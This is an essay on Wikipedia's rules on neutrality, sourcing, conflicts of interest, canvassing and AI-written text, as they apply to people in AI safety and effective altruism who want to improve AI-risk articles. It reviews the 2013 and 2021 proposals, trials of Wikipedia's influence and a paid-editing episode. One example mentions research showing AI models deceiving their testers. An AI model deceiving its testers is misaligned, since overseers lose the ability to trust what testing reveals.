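# Editing Wikipedia on AI risk: the case for it and the conflict-of-interest concerns

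## Wikipedia's rules on neutrality, sources and conflicts of interest

Since 2013, people in the AI safety field and the neighbouring effective altruist and rationalist communities have urged one another to improve Wikipedia's articles on AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes catastrophic harm. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it funds much work on AI risk. The rationalist community is centred on the web forum LessWrong. Do Wikipedia's rules allow people who work on AI risk, or who simply care about it, to edit those articles, and should those people edit them?

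### How an article takes shape

Anyone can change almost any Wikipedia article, and any other editor can undo ("revert") the change. Editors who keep reverting each other are in an "edit war", which they usually settle on the article's talk page, a public page where editors argue until they reach rough agreement. Nobody owns an article, so an organisation cannot dictate the contents of an article about itself or have the article removed on request, and other people may add facts that the organisation would rather leave out.

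If editors can't settle a dispute by discussion, they can post it on a noticeboard to bring in uninvolved people. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers with extra powers, can block an account. Editors can also face a topic ban, which forbids them to edit about a particular subject. The highest body is the Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors that rules on the worst conduct disputes. A long fight over Scientology reached the committee in 2008. It blocked all edits from internet addresses associated with the church and also banned several of the church's critics.

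Wikipedia's strictest rules are its policies, and the three that govern content are neutral point of view, verifiability and no original research. Guidelines are standards that editors should try to follow, with occasional exceptions. They include the rules on reliable sources, notability, conflicts of interest and canvassing. Essays and information pages have neither status, though editors cite them constantly. An administrator can block someone whose breach of a guideline causes disruption, so the difference between policies and guidelines matters less than it may seem.

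### What an article may contain

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to represent all the significant views published in reliable sources fairly, proportionately and, as far as possible, without bias. Editors cannot agree to set this policy aside. The weight a view gets depends on its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of what editors or the general public believe. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested in 2003, as a rough test, that editors should easily be able to support a majority view from standard reference works and name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. A view held by only a tiny minority does not belong in Wikipedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in a side article.

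An editor who thinks the experts underrate the danger from AI cannot correct them on Wikipedia and has to wait until reliable sources support that view. A sceptic likewise cannot delete a widely published warning because it seems far-fetched. Contested claims need attribution, so an article can report that a named researcher expects AI to threaten human survival but cannot state as fact that it will. The policy has no formula for how much space to give that researcher relative to critics, so editors have to use their judgement.

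Verifiability means that readers can check what they read against a published source. Editors must cite a source for every quotation and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. A reliable source is one with a reputation for checking facts, and peer-reviewed papers, academic books and established news organisations generally qualify. The source need not be neutral, so an advocacy group's report can support a sentence about what the group believes if the sentence attributes the belief to the group. Editors record their verdicts on frequently discussed outlets in Wikipedia's perennial sources list. They rate *Ars Technica* as generally reliable on science and technology, and *The Atlantic* as generally reliable with a caution about its opinion pieces. They reached no consensus on general academic repositories such as Zenodo, which do not filter for quality, and they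 advise finding out where a paper originally appeared.

AI safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed), company reports and forum posts, so Wikipedia's sourcing rules are especially restrictive for this field. By default, Wikipedia treats a preprint much like a blog post and rejects websites whose users write the content, including LessWrong. An editor may still cite self-published work by an established expert whose earlier work in the field has appeared in reliable, independent publications, but never as a source about another living person. Wikipedia's information page *When can you cite a preprint invoking expert SPS?* (an SPS is a self-published source) explains the limits of this exception. A preprint can support routine background, such as where a scientist works or that primordial black holes are a candidate for dark matter,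 but not the new result it reports. At most, an article might say that a team "claims" the result, and editors may decide that even this does not merit space. By the same reasoning, a forum post by a well-published alignment researcher could support a standard definition, but a new experiment in the same post would need to appear in a journal, at a conference or in serious press coverage before an article could include it.

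Wikipedia's definition of original research covers unpublished facts and also any combination of published material that reaches a conclusion none of the sources state, according to its information page on large language models. For example, an editor might cite one paper showing that AI models can deceive their testers and another showing that models are growing more capable. Even if the inference is sound, the editor may not add that deception is therefore a growing danger unless a published source draws that conclusion.

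To get its own Wikipedia article, a subject must be notable, meaning that it has significant coverage in reliable sources independent of it. A small AI safety institute might fail this test despite having many technical reports and admiring posts by its own staff, because none of these are independent.

### Conflicts of interest and the duty to disclose payment

Those rules apply to everyone, but Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, in its April 2024 wording, adds constraints for people with an outside tie to an article's subject. The tie may be a job, money, family, friendship, or a religious, political or academic relationship, and it counts when it could reasonably undermine the editor's duty to the encyclopedia. The guideline compares such an editor to a judge who is married to one of the parties in a case and so has a conflict however honest he or she may be. Beliefs and desires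 can also distort an editor's work, but the guideline treats this as bias, so worrying about AI is not in itself a conflict of interest. Someone who edits articles while involved in a campaign in the same area may have a conflict, and the guideline warns that what insiders regard as "getting the word out" can look like propaganda to everyone else.

Under the guideline, people with a conflict of interest should disclose it. The guideline strongly discourages them from editing the affected articles directly but does not completely forbid it. They may still make uncontroversial edits, such as repairing broken links, correcting spelling and removing obvious vandalism, although people with a financial tie have less freedom to make even these. An edit no longer counts as uncontroversial once anyone objects. The Wikipedia essay *An interest is not a conflict of interest*, which is not binding, argues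 for a permissive reading. It says that a conflict is not in itself a violation, and that conflicted editors are a valuable and largely untapped resource because they often know the subject best.

Since 16 June 2014, the terms of use of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, have required anyone who receives or expects money, goods or services in return for contributions to disclose their employer, client and any other relevant affiliation. The rule also covers talk-page comments. Disclosure is a condition of using the site, whereas the advice against direct editing is only a guideline. Someone who is paid to write an article, discloses this properly and then edits the article directly has therefore followed the binding rule but gone against strong advice. Even proper disclosure on Wikipedia may not satisfy the law. A Munich court ruled in 2012 that a company's edits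 are covert advertising when they aim to influence customers, because readers cannot be expected to search user pages and talk pages for a declaration.

It can be unclear whether an editor with a salary is being paid *for editing*. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure* gives the example of a professor, who must disclose the payment if the university pays them specifically to write about it on Wikipedia. The professor doesn't have to disclose anything if the university pays them to teach and do research and merely encourages its staff to contribute to Wikipedia in general. The Foundation wrote this passage for teachers, academics and staff of museums, libraries and archives, so applying it to the staff of a think tank or an advocacy group would mean reasoning by analogy.

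The recommended route for someone with a conflict runs through the talk page:

1. Disclose the tie on one's own user page, in a notice at the top of the article's talk page, or in the short summary that accompanies each edit. Paid editors should also mention it whenever they discuss the topic.
2. Post the proposed wording at the bottom of the talk page under the "edit COI" template, a tag that places the request in a queue for other editors, and explain the reason for the change. The guide for paid editors adds that they should point out anything contentious, such as the removal of criticism.
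3. Wait for an independent volunteer to review it. The reviewer should search for sources independently, look for missing criticism and check that the new text does not bury something unflattering in detail.
4. If the reviewer accepts the text, he or she adds it and names the person who requested it in the edit summary. A reviewer who declines will usually explain why.

New articles go through a parallel review called Articles for Creation. Volunteers may decline to act on any request and don't have to act quickly. When an article has few uninvolved editors, the person making the request can post at a related WikiProject (a group of editors who work on one subject) or at the conflict of interest noticeboard.

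Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline welcomes experts in their own fields and lets them cite their own publications within reason, as long as the citations are relevant and not excessive. When in doubt, they should propose the citation on the talk page. Adding many references to one's own work and none to anyone else's is spamming. Wiki Education's *Avoid conflicts of interest (COI)*, a training page for academics who teach with Wikipedia, says that neither they nor their students should edit articles based on their own publications. That is stricter than the guideline's text, but it may be a fair guide to how other editors react. In November 2025, a published author was discussed on Wikipedia's conflict of interest noticeboard for editing biographies of people he had written about and often citing himself. He replied that he wrote about what he knew, as many editors do. One editor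 wanted at a minimum to stop him citing his own books and articles, and thought he might need a topic ban as well.

### Recruiting other editors

Canvassing means notifying selected people of a Wikipedia discussion to influence its outcome. Wikipedia's canvassing guideline allows people to tell others about a discussion if the notice goes to a limited number of places, is neutrally worded, addresses a nonpartisan audience, and is posted openly. A notice that fails any one of these conditions is inappropriate.

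Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy mainly concerns people who run several accounts to deceive others. It also prohibits "meatpuppetry", which means persuading friends or colleagues to create accounts to support one side of a dispute. Penalties can include blocking all the accounts and banning the organiser.

Both rules apply beyond Wikipedia's own pages. In March 2022, an administrator asked Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee to take up canvassing on a Discord chat server used by members of the tropical cyclones WikiProject. The administrator argued that blocking the two editors named in the complaint would stop them from acting on requests but would not end the requests, because many of the server's members were involved.

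Neither rule clearly applies to a forum post that encourages readers to learn Wikipedia's rules and improve articles on many subjects, because it does not steer anyone towards a particular discussion. A LessWrong post that links to a vote on deleting an AI safety article and pleads with readers to save it fails on both wording and audience. Many real posts would fall between these two, such as one that names a single article, calls it unfair and asks for help. How editors judge such a post probably depends on whether an argument is already under way on the article's talk page and on what the new arrivals do there.

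### Text written by language models

Under the English Wikipedia's rules, someone who wants to improve dozens of articles cannot have a chatbot draft them. The first guideline on this, adopted on 24 November 2025 and quoted by Willison (2025), covered only new articles generated from scratch. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, volunteers accepted a much broader one on 20 March 2026, after reports to administrators about machine-written text had begun to overwhelm editors. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors joined the discussion and most were in favour.

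Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest "basic copyedits" to their own writing and adopt some of them after human review, provided that the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. The first exception originally allowed "refinements", but within about a week editors had changed this to "basic copyedits", the wording quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes basic copyedits narrowly, as fixes to spelling, punctuation, formatting and the occasional overlong sentence.

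Editors may still use a language model to find repetition in a long article or suggest an outline, but they have to check its suggestions against the sources. On talk pages, other editors may strike or hide obviously generated comments, and repeated use can lead to a block, which limits how much people with a conflict of interest can rely on models there. A style that seems generated is not enough to justify a sanction, because some people write that way. But once it is reasonably certain that a model wrote a passage, the person who wants to keep it has to show that it complies with the rules.

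### An illustration: three editors and two articles

Suppose three people want to improve Wikipedia's general article on AI safety and its article on a particular AI safety organisation. One is a student with no ties to the field, another is a researcher living on a grant from a funder of AI safety work, and the third is an employee of the organisation.

The student may edit both directly. Strong opinions about AI risk don't change this, though every edit still has to meet the content rules. The student's situation would change if they started a campus campaign for AI regulation, which could create a conflict of interest, or joined a talk-page dispute because a friend asked for another vote.

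If the grant pays for research and never mentions Wikipedia, the professor's example suggests that the researcher has no duty to disclose payment and can edit the article on AI safety as a welcome expert, citing his or her own papers sparingly. If the grant lists Wikipedia articles among its outputs, this is paid editing, so the researcher must name the funder and should propose changes on the talk page. A researcher with no link to the organisation can edit its article. One whose funder also supports the organisation, or who has close friends on its staff, should disclose the connection and request changes instead of making them. A researcher at a rival institute may also have a conflict, since writing on behalf of a competitor can create one. The guideline leaves editors to judge by common sense how close a connection is too close.

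An employee has a clear financial conflict of interest over their employer's article, and should disclose it and request changes on the talk page, making at most trivial fixes directly. If the organisation asked for the changes, or if editing is part of the job, disclosure is mandatory even for a talk-page comment. If the employee acts unprompted and unpaid in their own time, the duty to disclose comes from the conflict-of-interest guideline instead, but they should follow the same steps.

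The employee will find the least guidance on editing the article on AI safety. Editors have a financial conflict of interest on any topic with which they have a close financial relationship, and a strict reader could say that this includes a field their employer exists to promote. A more relaxed reader would answer that physicists earn their living from physics and Wikipedia welcomes them as editors. Both readings fit the text. Either way, a sentence about the employer in the general article needs the same care as the employer's own page. For the rest of the article, a cautious employee would disclose the job, edit the technical explanations directly, and use the talk page for anything about how likely catastrophe is, which policies would help, or how much space the field's critics should get.

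## The case for improving articles on AI risk

### The proposals of 2013

In July 2013, Lance Bush suggested on LessWrong that readers could do a lot of good for little effort by improving Wikipedia's articles on subjects the forum cared about, such as rationality, decision theory and AI. Bush planned to start with the article on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), then titled "Risks to civilization, humans, and planet Earth". The article had a thin section on AI, and it covered Mayan doomsday forecasts and Isaac Newton's predictions about the end of the world without clearly separating them from serious attempts to assess risk.

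Bush argued that people often form their first impression of a topic's credibility from such articles. Bush also hoped the articles would lead readers to further material, including the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit close to the forum. That second aim is harder to reconcile with Wikipedia's rules, although Bush denied having an agenda and wanted other people to review any large revisions.

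Brian Tomasik made a fuller argument that November on his website, Reducing Suffering. He argued that academics write too few summaries for everyone else because universities reward them for formal publications. In the time a scientist needs for one study, someone else could summarise tens or hundreds of existing ones. If each summary is worth even 0.5% to 5% as much as a new study, the summariser contributes more. Tomasik thought Wikipedia was usually the best place for summaries because it has more readers and more credibility than a personal site. In figures from 2015, pages on his site averaged about three views a day each, while a Wikipedia article he had created on insect euthanasia got about 12.

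His recommendation was modest, though. He encouraged people to add material they were already reading or knew well, and doubted that others should take up a subject just to write about it on Wikipedia, unless it was very important. He also preferred social science and philosophy to engineering, because he wanted society's wisdom to grow faster than its technological power. Within AI risk, a clear article on international cooperation over AI would fit this preference, but one on how to train AI models could also help people build more powerful ones.

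### The argument of 2021

Darius Meissner and Pablo Stafforini published the best-known version of the proposal, *Wikipedia editing is important, tractable, and neglected*, on 27 November 2021. It appeared on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, where Meissner posts as "imp4rtial". The title refers to three questions effective altruists often ask about a problem: how much good solving it would do, how easy it is to make progress, and how few people are already working on it. Before answering them, Meissner and Stafforini listed Wikipedia's main rules and warned readers not to use it for advocacy.

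Their first argument for the importance of this work was readership. Wikipedia was then the thirteenth most popular site on the web, and its articles often rank at or near the top of search results. An article about an organisation can get more views than the organisation's own website. They argued that most people would therefore reach far more readers by spending an hour on Wikipedia than by spending it on a blog post, a magazine article or a book.

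Meissner and Stafforini also argued that readers trust Wikipedia. A 2014 survey found that the British public trusted its contributors more than even the most trusted journalists. In a 2006 study by Thomas Chesney, subject experts gave articles an average credibility score of about 3, on a scale from 1 (very credible) to 7 (very incredible). Meissner and Stafforini admitted that this study was rather old. Trust also makes errors more harmful, so this point supports careful editing more than editing in general.

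They considered the work tractable because many articles on important subjects are incomplete, outdated or badly organised. Anyone can start by correcting a typo and work up to writing a new article. Wikipedia forbids original research, so editors don't need new ideas. A graduate student who has just written a literature review could add a simplified version to the relevant article.

Wikipedia editing may be neglected because Wikipedia is what economists call a public good. Everyone can use it without paying, and one person's use leaves no less for others. People tend to underproduce such goods because most of the benefit goes to somebody else. Editors also earn no money, work mostly anonymously and usually get less credit than they would for a book or a blog post. In a small field, one active editor can therefore make a noticeable difference.

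The post did well on the forum. The EA Forum Wiki's *Wikis* page lists it with 200 points and 43 comments. But one of the longest comments, by the experienced editor Vipul Naik, criticised the post's trusting tone towards Wikipedia.

### Which articles to improve

Meissner and Stafforini thought that the choice of article matters enormously, and gave five factors to consider:

- **Pageviews.** More is better.
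- **Audience.** An article on population ethics may have few readers, but more of them may be researchers or students who will go on to influence others.
- **Topic.** Global catastrophic risk matters more than toilet paper orientation, which has its own Wikipedia article.
- **Room for improvement.** It is easier to improve a poor article, especially if there are good sources that nobody has used yet.
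- **Language.** English articles usually get ten to a hundred times as many views as the same articles in other languages, and translators often work from them.

For example, they calculated that if one article gets 1,000 times as many views as another and its topic is 10 times as important, improving it is 10,000 times as valuable, all else being equal.

All else is rarely equal. Popular articles tend to be better already, as Meissner and Stafforini acknowledged, and they probably have more editors watching for changes. Suppose that an afternoon's work would improve the popular article only a fiftieth as much as the obscure one. Suppose also that the change has a 30% chance of surviving on the popular article and a 90% chance on the obscure one. The sum becomes:

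1,000 × 10 × (1/50) × (0.3/0.9) ≈ 67

The popular article still comes out ahead, but by a factor of 67 instead of 10,000. The ratio of readers may also be lower than 1,000. Commenters on the post reported about 12,000 views in a month for the article on effective altruism and 54 for the one on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. That is a ratio of about 222. If the two topics are equally important and the other assumptions stay the same, the popular article is ahead by only 1.5 to 1, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with guesses this rough.

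### Does Wikipedia change what people do?

Meissner and Stafforini cited two randomised trials as early evidence that Wikipedia affects the world. In the first, *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Thompson and Hanley tested whether scientists pick up ideas from Wikipedia. They paid PhD students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. In January 2015 they uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. The uploaded articles averaged over 4,400 views a month.

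Thompson and Hanley then measured how closely the wording of new chemistry papers matched each article. Over the following months, the papers' wording became slightly more similar to the articles that had been posted and slightly less similar to those that had been held back. The difference between the two changes was 0.033 percentage points, or about 2% of the typical similarity of 1.48%. Thompson and Hanley roughly estimated that each article had some influence on about 250 papers. The effect was strongest in introductions, where scientists describe their field, and weaker in methods sections.

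Using two statistical models designed for counts, they also estimated that papers cited in the posted articles got 91% more citations than those cited in the unposted ones. An ordinary regression also gave a positive result, but it was too uncertain to rule out chance, and the sample had only 107 papers.

Some of the findings changed between drafts. One version of the abstract attributed one in every 300 words of related papers to Wikipedia, and another attributed one in about 830. The latest abstract gives neither figure. Science News, in *Wikipedia has become a science reference source*, reported from an earlier draft that the effect was stronger in countries with weaker economies, but in the latest draft it is strongest in the richest countries. The paper's online record lists no journal and dates the last revision to August 2019. The basic result, that posting an article slightly shifts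 the wording of later papers, seems more reliable than the details.

The second trial, reported in *Wikipedia Matters* (Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues, 2020), was about tourism. The researchers chose 60 Spanish cities with fairly short articles in Dutch, French, German and Italian. For each city, they picked two of the four languages at random and added about two paragraphs and a photo to each of those articles, mostly by translating from Spanish Wikipedia. Spanish hotels record where their guests live, so they could check whether, for example, more Germans visited a city after its German article improved.

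In the tourist season, the additions raised overnight stays by about 9%, the figure that Meissner and Stafforini quoted. This estimate only just reached statistical significance, with a plausible range from almost nothing to nearly 20%. When Hinnosaar and colleagues included the winter months, the estimate fell to about 6% and was no longer significant. They also couldn't tell whether the additions created new trips or drew tourists away from other cities.

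The average covers large differences between articles. Stays rose by about 33% where the article had been among the shortest quarter, and did not change where it had been longer. In the version published in 2023 in the *Journal of Economics and Management Strategy*, short and incomplete articles still account for most of the effect. This suggests that room for improvement deserves much more weight in choosing what to edit than the simple sum gives it.

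About 93% of the text added in French, German and Italian during the trial was still there some four months later. A German administrator asked whether the researchers had a commercial interest and was satisfied with their answer. On Dutch Wikipedia, however, one editor removed all the additions within 24 hours and could not be persuaded to restore them. A follow-up by the same team, *Externalities in Knowledge Production* (2019), found that the additions led other people to edit the articles slightly more for two years but had a negligible effect on the articles' long-run growth. Editors can therefore count on the value of what they add, but probably not on prompting many further improvements by others.

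A third trial, published after the EA Forum post, extended the approach to law. Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, had law academics and students write 154 articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions, and uploaded half of them. Judges then cited the decisions with uploaded articles more often, by over 20% according to a university press release that ScienceBlog reposted. They also echoed the articles' wording. The effect appeared in the High Court, which has the heaviest caseload, but not in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. Thompson and colleagues think busy judges and their staff may rely on Wikipedia because it is quick.

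All three trials added uncontroversial information where Wikipedia had little or none. Before the legal trial, for instance, it had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases. The closest match in AI safety would be a missing or very short article on a technical subject, which a student or a busy policy adviser might use as an introduction. The trials provide much weaker evidence about long, disputed articles on whether AI could cause human extinction. They measured hotel stays, citations and wording, and none tested whether an article changed anyone's mind about a contested question.

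Even technical articles need readers to have an influence. Thompson and Hanley tested a second set of 45 articles, on econometrics, but the ones they uploaded got only about 100 views a month each, which left too little data for firm conclusions.

### The gaps in Wikipedia's coverage of AI risk

In 2021, one commenter on the post complained that Wikipedia had three overlapping articles, on existential risk from AI, the "AI control problem" and AI takeover. The commenter wanted to merge them, explain the sources of risk more clearly, and add recent research and forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive, and suggested that groups of students taking AI safety courses could do the work. Another commenter thought the article on the AI control problem was quite strong and was more worried about the one on longtermism.

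Wikipedia also had no article on AI safety until November 2022, and none on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, until 2025. Both articles later led to disputes among editors, so filling a gap can be harder than it looks. In June 2024, Wikipedia's WikiProject Effective Altruism still listed "Cooperative AI", the study of how AI systems can work together with each other and with people, as an article to create.

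The argument about readership has changed since 2021. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed social media and generative AI, especially search engines that answer questions directly, often with material from Wikipedia. This drop barely affects a calculation in which some articles have hundreds of times as many readers as others, but it means that page views increasingly leave out people who get Wikipedia's content elsewhere.

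Wikipedia also reaches people through language models. OpenAI reported in 2020 that English Wikipedia made up 3% of the training mix for GPT-3. It trained the model on Wikipedia more than three times over but used less than half of a much larger collection of web pages, so Wikipedia had more weight than its size would suggest. Chatbots that search the web can also retrieve and cite the current version of an article.

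Chatbots are trained partly on Wikipedia, so a better article on AI risk might improve their answers even for users who never visit the site. It is hard to say by how much, because the models are also trained on news reports, papers and forum posts about AI risk, and one improved paragraph may make no visible difference. The effect is probably largest where an article is one of the few clear explanations of a subject, which is a reason to work on neglected technical topics rather than famous ones.

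### WikiProject Effective Altruism

The post's most visible result was a WikiProject on effective altruism. In 2013, a commenter on Bush's post had suggested one on altruism, and Meissner and Stafforini raised the idea again. Soon after their post appeared, someone proposed the project, and it won enough support to go ahead. Its members set out to raise the main article on effective altruism to "good article" status, a quality rating that requires a review by another editor. They also listed articles to create or improve, and one forum user organised online editing sessions every two weeks in early 2022.

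By May 2024, WikiProject Effective Altruism's page carried a notice that the project was "believed to be inactive". It had 22 signatures, many of them from its first month, and had tagged 295 pages as relevant to its work. These included 232 rated articles, of which one had Wikipedia's top rating and two were "good articles". The project's list of new articles had only one entry, dated 4 December 2021, for an article on Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*.

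A list like that can miss a lot, because people can edit without recording it there. For example, a commenter pointed out in 2021 that the charity Evidence Action had no article. It later got one, which passed a good-article review in May 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Talk:Evidence Action*. In December 2025, the project's group page on the EA Forum still had an invitation to new members and an instruction that staff and board members of effective altruist organisations not edit their own organisation's article, but it listed no upcoming events. The post evidently persuaded a couple of dozen people to sign up, but it didn't create a lasting team.

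### Better than what?

One commenter, who liked the post and had shared it, objected that it often compared editing with doing nothing, or with activities that nobody had chosen for their social value. The commenter argued that EA Forum readers had better options. To learn a subject, they could take an online course, make flashcards, write a forum post or join a research training programme, and to get a job, they could do an internship or practise the skills it requires. The commenter also doubted that a record of Wikipedia edits would impress employers, and noted that, according to the post itself, editors get little credit.

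Meissner agreed with the general objection. He had begun comparing editing with the alternatives in an earlier draft, but cut the comparison because it had become unwieldy. He mainly wanted people to see editing as an option, since few effective altruists he had talked to had seriously considered it. He expected many people in the community had more valuable things to do, and said editing was an enjoyable hobby for him that hardly competed with other work. He defended the point about employers more firmly, and thought a Wikipedia profile was about as good a signal as a personal blog.

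Even if a problem is important, tractable and neglected, a particular person may have something better to do about it than edit Wikipedia. A researcher who could spend a week finding flaws in a method for monitoring AI models should probably do that instead of rewriting an article about monitoring.

Thompson and Hanley compared Wikipedia with the usual methods of spreading research, such as attending conferences. They paid $100 for each chemistry article and estimated that influencing another paper cost about $18 through Wikipedia and about $2,200 through those methods, which makes Wikipedia roughly 120 times as cost-effective. But they had to guess what share of a research grant goes on spreading the results, and the $100 leaves out their own time. Their calculation also compares two ways of publicising research, so a researcher can't use it to decide whether to publicise existing work or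 do more.

Editing is easiest to justify for people who have already done most of the work for another reason, as Tomasik argued in 2013. One reader of the 2021 post rewrote the article on aptamers while working on a master's thesis about them, and then found it useful to send to people who asked about the research. Meissner found that the article got about 50,000 views a year. A student who has just written a literature review on AI safety is in a similar position, if the review's main points appear in sources that Wikipedia accepts.

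## The case for restraint

People object when supporters of a cause organise to improve the articles about it, though they generally don't mind when a master's student rewrites the article on aptamers. Some of the objections apply even when the organised editors are honest and cite good sources.

### What editors choose to include

Wikipedia's neutrality policy covers which facts an article contains as well as how editors word them. An article can therefore be slanted even if every sentence is true. People who care about a movement tend to notice the omissions that matter to it, and they fill those first.

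In the comments on the 2021 EA Forum post, for example, one reader asked which edits had been valuable. Another answered that several effective altruists had updated the biographies of prominent people to highlight their founding roles in Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, or other ties to effective altruism. This second commenter mentioned Michael Kremer, a development economist who shared a Nobel prize in 2019, and thought the edits were accurate, smart and consistent with the spirit of Wikipedia.

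The edits may well have been accurate, but the editors in this example seem to have started with an affiliation and then looked for biographies to add it to. Someone who wanted a better biography of Kremer would start by reading the main profiles of him to see what they emphasize.

Suppose two of 50 substantial independent profiles of an economist mention in passing an affiliation with effective altruism. Wikipedia gives weight to facts according to their prominence in reliable sources, so a sentence in the opening paragraph would be too much, and a clause further down might be about right. Now suppose a group of editors adds a sentence about the affiliation to 40 biographies. Each edit is trivial, but anyone who reads several of the articles will get the impression that effective altruism plays a large part in the lives of eminent people, because nobody has added churches, political parties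 and other charities to the same biographies. The group is also unlikely to be as quick to add the affiliation to the biography of someone in disgrace.

The same could easily happen with AI risk. Many computer scientists have signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and a volunteer could add a true, well-sourced sentence about this to every signatory's biography. The biographies of scientists who read the letters and thought they were silly would get no matching sentence.

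Meissner and Stafforini argued that editors should fill real gaps and never promote anything. They warned that an overly favourable picture of effective altruism would probably backfire, and quoted Tomasik's advice to look for significant omissions and add the topics with the highest social value.

This is a good answer when someone is choosing which articles to edit. Wikipedia doesn't require volunteers to spread their effort evenly, and writing only about AI safety doesn't in itself make any article less neutral. The answer is weaker when someone is choosing what to add to an article, because supporters and critics disagree about what a complete article would contain and therefore about what counts as a gap. A member of Giving What We Can may think an article needs a line about the group that a biographer would consider padding.

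Editors can reduce the problem by reading the independent sources before deciding what to add, then giving each point, including unwelcome ones, roughly the space those sources give it. By that standard, the Kremer edits are fine if independent profiles regularly mention the connection, but not if the only support comes from the movement's own websites.

### The reaction to organised and paid editing

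Vipul Naik, who criticised the 2021 post for trusting Wikipedia too much, had already tried paying people to write articles. According to Naik's *Sponsored Wikipedia editing*, the payments began in April 2015 with a grant to one editor, Alex K. Chen. Naik paid $1 per 1,000 views of pages Chen had created before 2015, and $1 per 500 views of pages created during 2015. Naik also offered a one-off payment, normally $25, for each sufficiently good page that Naik had requested or approved. Chen earned $25 for an article on the entrepreneur Parker Conrad, $60 for a timeline of Reddit, and $35 instead of $60 for a timeline of Uber because Chen missed the deadline.

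Chen mostly ignored Naik's suggestions and created other pages, many of them too short or incomplete to earn the one-off payment. Chen was still paid $1 for every 500 views these pages received. At that rate, a new article with as many views as the one on effective altruism, about 12,000 a month, would have earned its author $24 a month with no further work. In 2016 Naik lowered the rates for older pages and asked Chen to complete roughly one article a week from a list.

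Naik also began paying Issa Rice and a friend of Rice's. Rice had helped arrange the deal with Chen. In April 2016 Naik advertised on the EA Forum for more writers, which brought in one person. Rice's friend recruited several high school students, who stopped after the summer. A second appeal that December, for writers on global health, attracted nobody.

The project ended abruptly in March 2017, after Wikipedia's editors argued about it on the conflict of interest noticeboard and the administrators' incidents noticeboard. In the 2021 comment, Naik recalled a "mass deletion episode" in which the team nearly lost the text of several articles before retrieving it. Much of the sponsored material is still on Wikipedia, according to Naik, and some of the work moved to a separate wiki of timelines that Rice manages with some of Naik's money.

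Naik drew on this episode in 2021, but also on years of unpaid editing. Naik thought many of Wikipedia's rules make sense in theory but that editors often apply them badly, so newcomers who expect justice will be shocked by their first dispute. Naik advised editors to keep copies of everything they write, because an article can survive for years before someone deletes it, and one suspicious edit may lead other editors to go through a person's entire history.

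Naik also warned effective altruists that some of their natural defences would make things worse. Editors who are already suspicious tend to treat appeals to a noble goal, or talk of page views, as evidence of a conflict of interest. This is awkward for Meissner and Stafforini, who used page views and social value to decide which articles deserve attention. If a volunteer honestly explains an edit by saying that the article has many readers and the topic matters for humanity's future, other editors may suspect promotion. Naik added that recruiting people elsewhere, including through the EA Forum post itself, could lead to accusations of canvassing.

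There were three kinds of editing that Naik still considered fairly safe:

- Quick fixes to spelling, grammar, formatting and broken links.
- Larger edits, or new articles, on subjects that are unlikely to attract zealous opponents, such as higher mathematics.
- Work that would be worth doing even if somebody deleted it, because the writer learned something or kept a copy to publish elsewhere.

Choosing quiet topics is harmless when an editor has no stake in the subject, but an editor with a conflict of interest who did so would be avoiding the independent review that Wikipedia's guideline recommends. It would probably also look much worse if anyone noticed.

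Other organised groups have had similar trouble. The Signpost (2022), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reported that in March 2022 the Arbitration Committee closed a case about coordinated editing by scientific sceptics. The committee banned one editor from writing about living people connected with scientific scepticism, and warned or reminded others about their behaviour. It also advised an outside group, Guerilla Skepticism on Wikipedia, about establishing a presence on Wikipedia, perhaps as a WikiProject. The committee therefore did not treat organising as wrong in itself, but preferred the group to do it where other editors could see. Effective altruists did this when they set up their own WikiProject.

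Seniority offers little protection. 404 Media reported that editors had indefinitely banned Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, for canvassing, two months after an administrator warned him about similar behaviour. The ban came before the minimum 72 hours of discussion had passed, so Sanger was briefly reinstated until the time was up. This fits Naik's description of enforcement as swift and unfriendly, although the editors did correct their procedural mistake.

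The Open Knowledge Association tries to make paid editing acceptable. It trains and pays people, mostly in countries with a low cost of living, to translate articles from one language edition to another. A commenter on the 2021 post who was working on the project said it had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff and had published hundreds of articles. Wikipedia's editors had pushed back at first, but the commenter thought greater transparency and more thorough quality checks had helped. This was an early, favourable view from inside the project. Translation reduces the problem of selection because translators start from text that other editors have already had a chance to challenge. But paid staff can produce articles faster than volunteers can check them, and a translator who doesn't know the subject may not notice an error in the original.

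When a commenter on the 2021 post raised Naik's project as a warning, Meissner agreed that it was probably best to avoid paid editing. He also advised people to stay out of highly political topics and to walk away from hostile editors. But he thought it would be a big mistake to conclude that effective altruists should have nothing to do with Wikipedia.

I see no reason in Naik's story to reject that conclusion, because the project combined payment by page view, outside recruitment and rapid production, all of which a volunteer can avoid.

 

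The best-known articles on AI risk are controversial, though, so a volunteer who follows Meissner's advice to avoid controversy will end up working on technical subjects and leave the question of human extinction to other people.

### When an article harms its subject

In March 2014, some LessWrong users wanted Wikipedia to have an article about the site. David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator then still active on LessWrong, warned them: "Having a Wikipedia article is a curse."

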